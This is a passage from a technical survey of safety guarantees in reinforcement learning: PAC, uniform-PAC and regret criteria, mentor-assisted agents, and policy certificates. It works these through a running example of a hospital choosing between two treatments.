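Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh wrote in 2015 that "a policy is safe" is a statement about belief given the observed data, but their test does not produce a probability for that belief. To get one, the hospital needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what it considered plausible before seeing the log. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the log to give a posterior distribution. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues say that one advantage of the prior is that it keeps a few unusual records from having too much influence.

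Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion applies this approach to policies. Let M be a possible model of the environment, V_M(π) the value of a policy in that model, and f(M | D) the posterior given the log. The criterion looks for the policy with the highest y such that

$$\Pr_{M\sim f(\cdot\mid D)}\big[V_M(\pi)\ge y\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Here D is fixed and the environment is uncertain, the reverse of the earlier guarantees. The hospital can say that, given its prior and its records, the policy's value is at least y with probability 95%. According to *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this is the most common robust objective for learning from logged data.

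The guarantee still concerns an average over episodes. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes δ as a limit on the probability that the policy "fails to achieve a return of at least y when deployed", where "return" again means the expected return. The percentile criterion deals only with epistemic uncertainty, as Lobo, Zick and colleagues explain in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

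Finding the best policy under this criterion is computationally hard, so researchers usually optimise the policy for the worst model in a set that contains the true one with high posterior probability. This approach can be very cautious. In a small example by Lobo and colleagues, the usual set gives a lower bound of 0.025 on the expected return, while a direct calculation from the posterior gives 0.17.

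The hospital can compute the posterior probability that the failure rate is at most α. Suppose α = 0.01 and the hospital has records of 50 patients on a new treatment, none of whom suffered a catastrophe. If it considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible beforehand, the posterior probability that the rate is at most 1% is only 40%. If its prior carried as much weight as 249 additional patients without a catastrophe, the posterior probability is 95%, but the hospital was already 92% sure before it saw any records. The prior matters less with more data. With 1,000 patients and no catastrophe, both priors give a probability above 99.99%.

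Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues object to safety constraints based on belief because searching through many policies can produce a false belief that one of them is safe. The probability of this error can rise to 1 as the number of policies grows. The objection is correct for beliefs based on separate confidence bounds for each policy, but weaker against a full Bayesian posterior. If environments occurred as often as the prior assumes, at most 5% of the policies released at a posterior probability of 95% would be unsafe, regardless of how the algorithm found them or how often it had tried before.

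But a hospital has one patient population, and its prior may be badly wrong about it. Haroon and Fleming calculated a simple posterior for each of their certificates, using the same labels that had led to it. The posterior probability that a certificate was false averaged 0.04, while the actual rate averaged 0.43. Certificates appear when the labelled sample looks cleaner than the data it came from, and the prior was too weak to correct for this.

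## Guarantees that cover every episode of a learning agent

The guarantees so far separate the patients in the log from those who later receive the learned policy. When an agent learns online, they are the same people. The agent treats patient k under a policy π_k computed from the first k−1 patients, and the result becomes data for patient k+1. δ is therefore a probability over the agent's whole history, including every patient it will ever treat and what happens to them. This makes δ even easier to confuse with the chance that an episode fails. Such a guarantee covers every episode, but it still limits only the value gap.

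### Counting mistakes

Write Δ_k again for the value gap V(π\*) − V(π_k) in episode k. The number of ε-errors, or ε-mistakes, is

$$N_\varepsilon=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathbf 1\{\Delta_k>\varepsilon\},$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The outcome of episode k does not appear in the formula, so a catastrophe on Fast never counts, while giving a patient Steady counts for any ε below 0.19. π_k is random because it depends on earlier patients, but once the agent has computed it, Δ_k is a fixed number. Patient k's own result can affect the count only by changing the policies for later patients.

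*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) instead measures the gap from the state in which episode k begins, so the same policy can be a mistake for one patient and not for another. What happens to the patient after arrival still doesn't affect whether the policy counts as a mistake. *EUBRL* (2025) still uses the count, defining an algorithm's sample complexity as the number of episodes that are not ε-optimal. It proves a bound of order (H²SA/ε² + HS²A/ε)·log(1/δ), leaving out further logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode.

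### Where "for all" stands

Regret is the sum of the gaps, R(T) = Δ₁ + … + Δ_T, rather than a count of the large ones. Dann and colleagues compare several criteria based on this count and on regret. In the table, F is a known bound that differs from row to row.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| PAC | For a chosen ε: Pr[N_ε ≤ F(ε, δ)] ≥ 1−δ |
| Uniform-PAC | Pr[for all ε > 0: N_ε ≤ F(ε, δ)] ≥ 1−δ |
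| High-probability regret | For a chosen T: Pr[R(T) ≤ F(T, δ)] ≥ 1−δ |
| Uniform high-probability regret | Pr[for all T: R(T) ≤ F(T, δ)] ≥ 1−δ |
| Expected regret | For every T: E[R(T)] ≤ F(T) |

In the PAC rows, F may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and log(1/δ). The position of "for all" determines whether the set of bad histories can differ for each ε. Under plain PAC it can, so the chance that at least one of 100 such bounds fails could be as high as 100δ. Under uniform-PAC, one set of good histories, with probability at least 1−δ, must work for every ε. A pessimistic learner's good event is similar, since it covers every state, action and step at once.

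All five criteria depend only on the sequence of gaps. Two agents with the same gaps therefore satisfy the same criteria, even if one has ten times as many catastrophes as the other.

### What each criterion allows

A PAC guarantee at ε = 0.1 allows a gap of 0.05 in every episode forever. Many PAC algorithms behave this way because they stop learning once they find a policy that is good enough. Their regret then grows in proportion to T.

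A regret bound has a different weakness, because an agent can satisfy it and still never stop making 0.1-mistakes. For example, an agent could give Steady to patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and Fast to everyone else. After a million patients, 1,000 have received Steady, and the regret is 1,000 × 0.19 = 190. This regret grows like √T, which is about the best possible in the worst case. Dann and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a high-probability regret bound does not imply any finite PAC bound.

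The conversion from PAC to regret works only for a suitable T, and the regret bound it gives is loose. Suppose the agent makes 1/ε² mistakes that each add 1 to the regret, and then stays ε below optimal in every other episode. For a million patients, the best choice is roughly ε = 0.01, which gives a regret of 10,000 from the mistakes and about 9,900 from the small gaps. This total is of order T^{2/3}, whereas √T would be only 1,000.

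An agent that uses the inferior treatment forever with probability δ, and the best one otherwise, satisfies any high-probability regret bound. But its expected regret grows in proportion to T, because the expectation averages over all histories, including the bad ones. No algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than T, even when there are only two treatments that either succeed or fail.

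The proof compares two hospitals. In both, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 1/2 + a/2. Treatment 2 succeeds with probability 1/2 in hospital A, where it is worse, and 1/2 + a in hospital B, where it is better. A finite PAC bound means that in hospital A, with some probability q > 0, the agent uses treatment 2 at most N times. Results from N patients cannot distinguish the hospitals with certainty. The agent therefore also uses treatment 2 at most N times in hospital B, with probability at least q(1−2a)^N. For a = 0.1 and N = 50, that is about q/70,000. When this happens, the agent gives nearly all patients in hospital B the worse treatment, which lowers each one's probability of success by a/2, so the expected regret grows in proportion to the number of patients, T.

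Uniform-PAC avoids the weaknesses of plain PAC and of high-probability regret, although it cannot escape this last result. If its bound is of order C/ε², Dann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the gaps converge to zero and the regret is of order √(CT), again up to logarithms. The regret bound follows from an integral that Steier calls the bridge between the two criteria. A gap Δ_k is the length of the interval of ε values below it, so adding up the gaps is the same as integrating the mistake counts:

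$$R(T)\ \le\ \int_0^H\min\{T,\,C/\varepsilon^2\}\,d\varepsilon\ \le\ 2\sqrt{CT}.$$

The part of the integral below ε = √(C/T) contributes √(CT), and the part above contributes at most the same amount, so the regret is at most 2√(CT). For a million patients and C = 1, this bound is 2,000, a tenth of the PAC agent's regret.

### Error bars that hold forever

To satisfy uniform-PAC, an agent has to keep learning, and its error bars have to remain valid through infinitely many updates. Error bars of the usual width, c/√n after n samples, eventually fail for any constant c. Suppose such a bar misses the true mean 5% of the time at each sample size, and someone checks it at 100 sizes, each far larger than the one before. The checks are almost independent, so the bar holds at all of them with probability of only about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest deviations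 of an average shrink like √(log log n / n), slightly more slowly than 1/√n, so the bar has to be wider by a factor that grows like √(log log n).

Older PAC algorithms avoid the problem by using only a limited number of observations, which requires knowing ε in advance. Several regret algorithms instead use error bars of width √(log T / n), where T is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of observations of the action in question. These bars remain valid, but they widen for any action the agent stops using. The agents are optimistic, meaning they add the error bar to each estimate to favor untried actions. As T grows, this sum eventually becomes higher for the unused action than for the others, and the agent tries it again. With bars of exactly this width, an agent would give Steady to about 370 of the first million patients, 570 of the first billion and 765 of the first trillion,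 and the count would keep growing without limit.

The bar therefore has to depend on n alone. A simple way is to give sample size n its own share of δ, such as δ/(n(n+1)), which leads to a width of order √(log n / n). Dann and colleagues do better with UBEV, an optimistic algorithm whose bars match the law of the iterated logarithm:

$$\phi(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln\max\{e,n\}+\ln(18SAH/\delta)}{n}}.$$

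Before every episode, UBEV works backward from the last step, adds these bars to its estimates of the reward and of the next state's value, and selects the action with the highest score. It then runs the episode and updates its counts. As in the offline proof, δ enters through a single good event, here that every estimate stays within its error bar in every episode. If this event holds, the gap in each episode is at most a weighted sum of error bars. Each visit to a state and action shrinks its bar, so only a limited number of episodes can have a large sum.

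With probability at least 1−δ, for all ε at once, the number of mistakes is at most of order

$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{1+\varepsilon S^2A,\ S\},$$

times logarithmic factors. For ε below 1/(S²A), no algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of H and logarithms. The numbers are still very large. For five states, three actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the expression is 75 million before the constants and logarithms. In tests on random problems, including one of this size, UBEV learned much faster than an almost identical algorithm with √(log T / n) bars.

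With δ = 0.05, the formula gives φ(278) just below 0.19 for the choice between Steady and Fast. On the good event, Fast's score is always at least its true value of 0.99, so UBEV never chooses Steady again once 278 patients have received it.

Later authors extended uniform-PAC to problems with too many states to list. Wu and colleagues cover general classes of models. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) covers problems in which the value of every policy is linear in known features and each action leads to a predictable next state. Counting the mistakes does not show which episodes they are. The certificates in the next section address this gap.

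### A limit for every round

Uniform-PAC also does not limit how late the mistakes can happen. In the running example, after UBEV has tried Steady on 277 patients, Steady's score is 0.9903, only slightly above Fast's true value. UBEV makes its last mistake when it tries Steady once more, after Fast's error bar has shrunk below 0.0003, which takes about 120 million patients.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, propose a criterion that excludes such late mistakes:

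$$\Pr\big[\text{for all } t:\ \Delta_t\le F(\delta,t)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

In a useful guarantee, F falls as t grows, and the best possible rate is of order 1/√t. A guarantee with this rate implies uniform-PAC, because a gap that never exceeds c/√t can be larger than ε only in the first c²/ε² rounds. Uniform-PAC does not imply a guarantee with this rate, since Liu and colleagues prove that a well-known optimistic algorithm with iterated-logarithm bars cannot reach it, although the algorithm's mistake counts are nearly optimal.

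Algorithms that eliminate actions do reach the 1/√t rate. Such an agent alternates between the treatments until their error bars no longer overlap, then permanently drops the worse one. With the simple bars based on δ/(n(n+1)), the agent would give Steady to about 1,000 patients before dropping it. That is more than three times as many as under UBEV, but all of them are among about the first 2,000 patients. Liu and colleagues' algorithm also achieves this rate for problems with several steps, but it enumerates every deterministic policy. With five states, three actions and ten steps, there are 3⁵⁰ such policies, or about 7 × 10²³.

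Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, study two players who learn by playing each other repeatedly. The gap is how much the players could gain in total if each responded perfectly to the other's current strategy. If players see only their own results, the gap cannot shrink faster than t^{−1/4} with high probability. Hait and colleagues achieve t^{−1/2} when the players also see each other's actions. The problem is difficult because the players can measure how good a pair of strategies is only by trying other, possibly bad, ones.

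Their strategies are random, and the gap is an average over the random choice of action. In the treatment example, a policy that picks Steady for one patient in 100 has a gap of only 0.0019. Such a guarantee can therefore hold in every round even though some late patients get the worse treatment. When each patient needs only one decision, Liu and colleagues instead use the gap of the treatment actually chosen.

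The count can be made to depend on failures if the problem has a safety constraint. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, give the first uniform-PAC algorithm for constrained problems. They count the episodes in which the policy falls more than ε short of the best allowed value, and separately count those in which it violates a constraint by more than ε. The violation is an average over episodes, but it can still measure failure probability if the constrained quantity is the indicator from the safety tests, which is 1 for an episode without a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. If the constraint requires an average of at least 1−α, the second count is the number of episodes in which the policy's failure probability exceeds α + ε.

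For α = 0.005, the best allowed policy in the running example chooses Fast for half the patients at random. Its value is 0.895, and one patient in 200 suffers a catastrophe. The guarantee is weak at this level of precision because the bound grows like ε⁻⁷, a factor of 10²¹ at ε = 0.001.

### What carries over to a fixed policy

An offline policy has the same gap in every episode after its release. If the gap is at most ε, there are no ε-mistakes, and otherwise every episode is one:

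$$N_\varepsilon=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_D)\le\varepsilon,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A finite bound on the count is then equivalent to the usual offline guarantee. Uniform-PAC would require the gap to be exactly zero with probability at least 1−δ, since any positive gap leads to infinitely many mistakes at every smaller ε. That is possible when one treatment is clearly better, as Fast is, but no finite log is enough to ensure it when the treatments may be arbitrarily close. Measuring the gap from each patient's starting state changes little, because an endless stream of patients still contains infinitely many mistakes if a positive share of them arrive in states where the policy falls short by more than ε.

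A hospital can borrow the idea of using a single good event to support many statements. The pessimistic bound already does this for ε. On its good event, the gap is at most twice the average penalty, so the hospital can read off the ε it has achieved without choosing one beforehand.

A guarantee that holds at every dataset size requires wider error bars. Suppose a hospital keeps adding records from patients whose doctors still choose the treatment, and recomputes its policy after each one. It releases the policy as soon as the error bars are narrow enough or the results look convincing. Error bars designed for one fixed sample size do not justify stopping this way, because the hospital has had many chances to stop when the data happen to be misleading. Bars based on δ/(n(n+1)) hold at all sizes at once, so the hospital may stop at any time. With 1,000 patients on each treatment and δ = 0.05,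 this widens the bar from 0.047 to 0.095. The guaranteed gap becomes 0.191, just too large to exclude Steady. If the hospital instead plans ten analyses in advance and divides δ equally among them, the bar at this size is 0.058.

### An agent that respects precedent

A different kind of guarantee makes the catastrophe itself the event whose probability it limits. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider an agent with a single endless life and no resets. It can ask a mentor, such as an experienced doctor, to act in its place. The agent starts with a list of possible models of the world, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

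1. It keeps the models with the highest weights until their total exceeds β, for example 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the highest value under the least favourable of these models.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs. If the drawn mentor would beat the worst-case value from step 2 by more than a random margin, or if that value is zero, the real mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

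Let E be some event that has never happened, such as the use of a dangerous combination of drugs. Let μ_E be a model that agrees with the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. If w(μ_E) is its prior weight, then

$$\Pr_{\text{history}}\big[\text{the agent itself ever causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big]\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

The proof depends on μ_E staying among the kept models. As long as it does, an action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or calls the mentor. Until E happens, μ_E and the true model make identical predictions, so their weights change by the same factor. The probability that the true model's weight ever drops to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c. If μ_E starts with a weight of 0.001 and β is 0.99995, μ_E can drop out only if its weight falls by a factor of 20, which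 happens with probability at most 5%.

The probability here covers the agent's entire life, including the world's responses, the mentor's actions and the agent's random draws. The theorem assumes that the true world is on the list, that the rewards the agent receives always exceed some positive minimum, and that a program within given limits on time and memory could recognise E. The list must also contain every model within corresponding limits. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

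This guarantee is much closer than a value gap to what people usually mean by safety, but the event must be defined carefully. In the theorem, E is a set of histories that end with an action, so whether E has happened is settled as soon as someone acts. "Giving a patient Fast" can be such an event. The theorem doesn't give the same protection against a catastrophe that strikes one patient in 100 after the decision, because μ_E then lowers the average value of Fast without making it zero, and the agent may accept the risk. The theorem also protects only against first occurrences, so a hospital whose records already contain ten catastrophes on Fast would get no protection against an eleventh.

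Nobody can calculate the bound without knowing the prior weight of μ_E, which depends on the unknown true world. The algorithm is also intractable except with very simple lists of models. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the chance of asking for help approaches zero, but they give no rate for either.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar cases

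Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, obtain explicit rates with a different set of assumptions. At step t, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's condition, and either acts or asks the mentor. Let s_t be the probability that its action avoids a catastrophe at this step, given that none has happened before. The product of these numbers over T steps is the probability of getting through the whole run without one. The regret compares this product with the mentor's on the same inputs:

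$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}s_t^{\text{mentor}}-\prod_{t=1}^{T}s_t^{\text{agent}}.$$

The goal is for the expected regret to approach zero while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. The bound has no δ. It limits how much more likely a catastrophe is with the agent in charge than with the mentor, averaged over the agent's random choices and, in one version, the inputs.

The agent's safety therefore depends heavily on the mentor's record. A mentor who avoids a catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step has a 9.5% chance of causing at least one in 1,000 steps. An agent that copies this mentor perfectly has the same chance, even though its regret is zero.

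Plaut and colleagues first prove that the goal cannot be achieved in general. In their construction, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into many short sections, each with its own correct action. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but the agent can learn about a section only by asking the mentor there. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and far fewer questions than sections, the agent guesses wrongly about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent has about a 4 in a million chance of surviving the run, whereas the mentor is certain to survive.

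The positive result assumes local generalisation, which means that taking the mentor's action for a similar input is almost as safe as taking the mentor's action for the current one. It also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online problems. For some of these classes, the inputs must also be sufficiently spread out. The algorithm mostly follows a standard online learning method, but before taking an action, it asks for help if the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. The learning method keeps the number of wrong actions low, and asking for help limits how dangerous each one can be.

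If n numbers describe each input, the expected regret is of order T^{−1/(2n+1)} log T, and the number of questions is roughly of order T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}. For a million steps and n = 1, leaving out constants, the regret is 0.14 and the agent asks 100,000 questions. For n = 10, the agent asks about 720,000 questions, but the regret bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. They give the example of a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, no agent can know which is which. They also criticise guarantees that compare an agent with a reference policy only from the agent's current situation. By that standard,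 an agent that has already lost all chance of further reward performs perfectly, because no policy could do better from there. They include Cohen and Hutter's result on reward among these guarantees.

The agent and the mentor instead start from the same state and follow separate paths. With help and local generalisation, the gap between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's grows more slowly than T, as does the number of questions the agent asks. A fixed chance of early, permanent ruin would make that gap grow in proportion to T, so this guarantee rules it out in the long run. It does not rule out catastrophes that each affect only one patient. If the mentor gives everyone Fast, an agent that does the same has zero regret, but one patient in 100 still suffers the catastrophe.

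## Certificates issued before each episode

A uniform-PAC guarantee limits how many of a hospital's patients will receive a poor policy, but it does not identify which ones. Patient outcomes do not identify them either, because each episode produces one random return and the value gap is not observed. Performance can also drop suddenly during learning, for example when the agent tries an unfamiliar treatment. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore require the agent to issue a certificate before each episode, while a person can still intervene.

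### The IPOC conditions

Before treating patient k, the agent observes the patient's background information, or context. It then outputs its policy π_k and two certificates: an interval I_k for the policy's value and an upper bound ε_k on the value gap Δ_k. Both certificates apply to the current context, so V_k(π) means the average return of π over patients with the same background as patient k.

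The agent satisfies an IPOC bound (short for "individual policy certificates") if, with probability at least 1−δ, condition 1 holds together with either 2a or 2b:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | For all k: V_k(π_k) lies in I_k, and Δ_k ≤ ε_k |
| 2a (cumulative version) | For all T: ε₁ + … + ε_T ≤ F(T, δ) |
| 2b (mistake version) | For all ε > 0: at most F(ε, δ) episodes have ε_k > ε |

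F also depends on the environment, for example on its number of states.

If returns lie between 0 and H, an agent could satisfy condition 1 alone by issuing the interval [0, H] and the gap bound H before every episode. The second condition rules this out by forcing the certificates to shrink. Since Δ_k never exceeds ε_k on the good histories, limiting the certificates also limits the gaps, so condition 2a implies a regret bound and 2b implies uniform-PAC. Under 2a alone, an agent may keep issuing large certificates forever, provided they become rare enough.

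Certificates improve on uniform-PAC because the hospital can see ε_k. If all patients have the same context, the hospital can wait for the first certificate below 0.1 and keep the policy it was issued for. Under 2b, that certificate arrives within F(0.1, δ) + 1 episodes. A uniform-PAC agent would also have produced good policies by then, but the hospital could not have identified one.

### Two bounds from one model

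Optimistic agents such as UBEV compute an upper bound on the best value before each episode. The algorithm ORLC adds a lower bound on the value of its own policy, using the same estimates of rewards and next-state probabilities. For each state and action, the lower bound is the estimated reward plus the average lower bound at the next state, minus an error bar. ORLC still selects the action with the highest upper bound, and it carries that action's two bounds back to the previous step. The bounds at the starting state, L_k and U_k, form the interval I_k, of length ε_k.

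On the good event, U_k is at least the best value and L_k is at most the value of π_k, so

$$\Delta_k=V_k(\pi^*)-V_k(\pi_k)\ \le\ U_k-L_k=\varepsilon_k.$$

The lower bound is harder to justify than the upper one. Standard inequalities for averages require a target that does not depend on the data, but π_k is computed from the same data as the estimates. A common solution is to bound the error in all next-state probabilities together, which widens the intervals by a factor of about √S. Dann and colleagues instead apply the inequality to the best policy's value, which is fixed, and bound the remaining difference using the gap between the agent's upper and lower bounds at the next step.

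This distance also allows tighter upper bounds, so the agent explores more efficiently. With ORLC, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of order SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For five states, three actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this expression equals 900,000, compared with 75 million for UBEV. Part of the improvement comes from ORLC's assumption that the environment responds the same way at every step of an episode, which makes the problem easier. But in simulations with 20 states, ORLC also learned faster than a version of UBEV adapted to this assumption.

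A second algorithm, ORLC-SI, handles patients with different contexts. It assumes that rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in the context and estimates them by least squares, so its error bars are wide for unusual patients. It satisfies only the cumulative condition. The error bars for an unused action can widen again as data on other contexts accumulate, so the agent retries inferior actions forever.

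### A change in the patient population

Dann and colleagues tested ORLC-SI in a simulated problem with 10 states, 40 actions, five steps and contexts described by ten numerical characteristics. Four of these characteristics were rare for the first two million episodes and then became as common as the others. Their example is a call centre after a regional outage, but a hospital could face the same change if it suddenly received many patients with a condition it had seldom treated. The value gap and the certificates both jumped at the change. The correlation between them was 0.94.

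The guarantee still holds after such a change because it covers any sequence of contexts, even one chosen by an adversary. But it requires that patients with the same context keep responding to treatment in the same way. If a bacterium becomes resistant to a drug, the old records are misleading, and the certificates can stay narrow while the policy gets worse.

In a second simulation, with one decision per episode and eight million episodes, the correlation was 0.88. When the certificate exceeded 0.2, the true gap also exceeded 0.2 in just over 42% of cases. A hospital that called a doctor for every such certificate would therefore call one unnecessarily more than half the time. Such false alarms are expected because the certificates have to be valid in the worst case.

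In a third simulation, with 100 actions and no contexts, the certificates also rose in the occasional episodes where the agent explored an inferior action. A simpler warning system that flags patients unlike those seen before would have failed there, because every episode looks alike.

### A narrow certificate and a harmed patient

Dann and colleagues call I_k a "return certificate", but by "return" they mean the expected total reward. They emphasise this, and explain that chance in the environment generally makes it impossible to predict the actual total accurately.

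In the running example, suppose ORLC learns online with δ = 0.05 and the averages so far equal the true values. With the tighter of the paper's two sets of error bars, three of its patients could have these certificates:

| Patient | Interval for the value | Gap bound | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, after 100 others on Steady | 0.57 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Fast, after 10,000 others on Fast | 0.966 to 1 | 0.034 | 1 |
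| Fast, after 10,000 others on Fast | 0.966 to 1 | 0.034 | 0 |

The patient with the worst certificate is the only one who was never at risk of a catastrophe. The other two receive Fast and have identical certificates. More data narrows the interval for Fast towards 0.99, which is the average over everyone who receives it, so the certificate is correct for both patients even though the third is harmed.

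### Certificates for bad outcomes

Dann and colleagues suggest certificates for CVaR, the average return over a given worst fraction of episodes, as future work. A perfect CVaR certificate for Fast would be 0 at the 1% level and 0.80 at the 5% level. Every patient on Fast would still get the same certificate, but it would show how bad the worst outcomes are.

Later work has supplied parts of such a certificate. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati et al., 2019) presents an agent that explores in order to learn a policy with high CVaR. The agent makes its estimates optimistic by moving probability from the lower tail of the return distribution to the upper tail. The paper proves that this operation converges in the long run and remains optimistic when evaluating a policy with finitely many states. But an optimistic estimate corresponds to U_k, and a hospital worried about the tail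 mainly needs L_k.

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) gives bounds on the entire return distribution of a given policy from logged data. The bounds for its mean, quantiles and CVaR hold simultaneously with high probability. A hospital could use them to test a policy's safety on records held out of training. The problem is different for ORLC, whose policy changes before every episode and depends on all the data so far.

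*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) computes certificates from N independent simulated episodes of a policy. They limit a sum of the CVaRs of the cost at each step, which is a different quantity from the CVaR of the whole episode's return. With T steps and costs that span a range R, the error bar for each step at level u is

$$\frac{R}{u}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

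Tail certificates need many more episodes because of the factor 1/u. With 1,000 one-step episodes, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the error bar is 0.043 for the ordinary average (u = 1) but 0.86 at the 5% level (u = 0.05). Reducing 0.86 to 0.043 would take 400,000 episodes.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) instead considers an agent that has a known safe policy to fall back on. Before each round, the agent adjusts its policy to keep the expected loss for the current context within a tolerance. If the loss is the failure indicator from the safety tests, the tolerance limits the probability of failure for patients like the current one.

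### One δ for all patients or one for each

In the IPOC definition, "for all k" stands inside the probability. Steier credits policy certificates to the 2019 paper but defines them one episode at a time:

$$\text{IPOC:}\quad \Pr\big[\text{for all } k:\ \Delta_k\le\varepsilon_k\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$
$$\text{Steier:}\quad \text{for a given } k,\quad \Pr\big[\Delta_k\le U_k\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

In the second line, U_k is Steier's symbol for the gap bound. The gap is an average over starting states, so the certificate is about the average patient, whereas an IPOC certificate takes the current patient's context into account.

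Suppose a hospital issues 1,000 certificates at δ = 0.05. If the guarantee applies to each certificate separately, up to 50 may be wrong on average, and every history could contain 50 wrong certificates. If the guarantee applies to all the certificates jointly, at least 95% of histories contain no wrong certificate. The average can still be as high as 50, because all 1,000 certificates may be wrong in up to 5% of histories. In practice, wrong certificates would often come in long runs, since consecutive certificates are based on nearly the same data.

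The difference between separate and joint guarantees matters most when someone selects episodes by their certificates. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate falls below the desired tolerance. This rule tends to select certificates that are too low by chance, so a separate 95% guarantee for each episode does not carry over to the selected one. Repeated safety tests eventually pass a bad policy for a similar reason. A joint guarantee still covers the selected episode, because on a good history every certificate is correct, whichever one the hospital chooses and whenever it chooses.

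A hospital can convert separate guarantees into a joint one by dividing δ among the certificates. Dividing 0.05 among 1,000 certificates gives each 0.00005, which makes a Hoeffding error bar about 69% wider. ORLC's guarantee has no limit on the number of episodes. Its proof defines seven kinds of estimation error, each covering all episodes, and uses error bars wide enough that the probabilities of these errors add up to at most δ.

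### A certificate from a fixed log

A pessimistic offline learner produces a certificate as a by-product. If the log belongs to the good event, the learner's estimate V̂₁(x) lies below the true value of the learned policy π_D for every starting state x.

The argument works backward from the end of the episode, where both the estimate and the true remaining value are zero. Suppose the estimate for step h+1 is nowhere above the true value under π_D, and let a be the action that π_D selects in state x at step h. Then

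$$\widehat V_h(x)=\widehat Q_h(x,a)\ \le\ (\mathbb B_h\widehat V_{h+1})(x,a)\ \le\ (\mathbb B_hV^{\pi_D}_{h+1})(x,a)=V^{\pi_D}_h(x).$$

The first inequality holds because pessimism never overestimates a backup on the good event. The second holds because a backup is an average, and replacing the next step's estimates with larger numbers cannot lower it. Repeating this down to step 1 gives

$$\Pr_D\big[\text{for all } x:\ \widehat V_1(x)\le V^{\pi_D}_1(x)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

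The guarantee is joint because "for all x" is inside the probability. The hospital can look up V̂₁(x) for each arriving patient, and a single δ covers all of them, regardless of how many arrive or how the mix of conditions changes.

The hospital can use V̂₁ like the lower bound in a safety test and release π_D if V̂₁ is at least a required value v₀. Unlike a safety test, this does not require separate test records, because the good event already accounts for the search through policies. In the running example, the certificate for Fast at δ = 0.05 is its pessimistic score of 0.943, which is above Steady's 0.80.

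The certificate would be useless if it were always near zero, as an IPOC certificate would be without the second condition. The decomposition by Jin and colleagues also limits how low it can be. On the good event,

$$\widehat V_1(x)\ \ge\ V^{\pi^*}_1(x)-2\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Gamma_h\,\Big|\,s_1=x\Big].$$

The hospital cannot compute the right-hand side, because it depends on the unknown best policy, but it can compute V̂₁. With several steps, V̂₁ may be zero. Suppose there are ten state-action pairs, ten steps, 1,000 episodes spread evenly over the pairs, δ = 0.05, and the unspecified constant in the linear penalty is 1. The penalty at each step is about 39. No return can exceed 10, so the certificate is zero for every patient. Reducing the total penalty over an episode to 5 would take about ten million episodes.

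Bounding the value gap also requires an upper bound on the best value. As in ORLC, the hospital could compute one from the same log by adding error bars, with a share of δ for any additional estimates. In the running example, this bounds the gap at 1 − 0.943 = 0.057. If the log contained no patients on Fast, adding more Steady patients would still bring the lower bound on Steady's value toward 0.80, but the bound on Steady's gap could never fall below 0.20, because Fast might be perfect.

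### Decisions a certificate can support

A doctor can compare the lower end of the interval with the known value of an alternative. If the usual treatment has a value of 0.80 and the interval for the new policy starts at 0.943, the new policy is better on average. If the interval for an unusual patient starts at 0.40, the doctor may prefer to take over.

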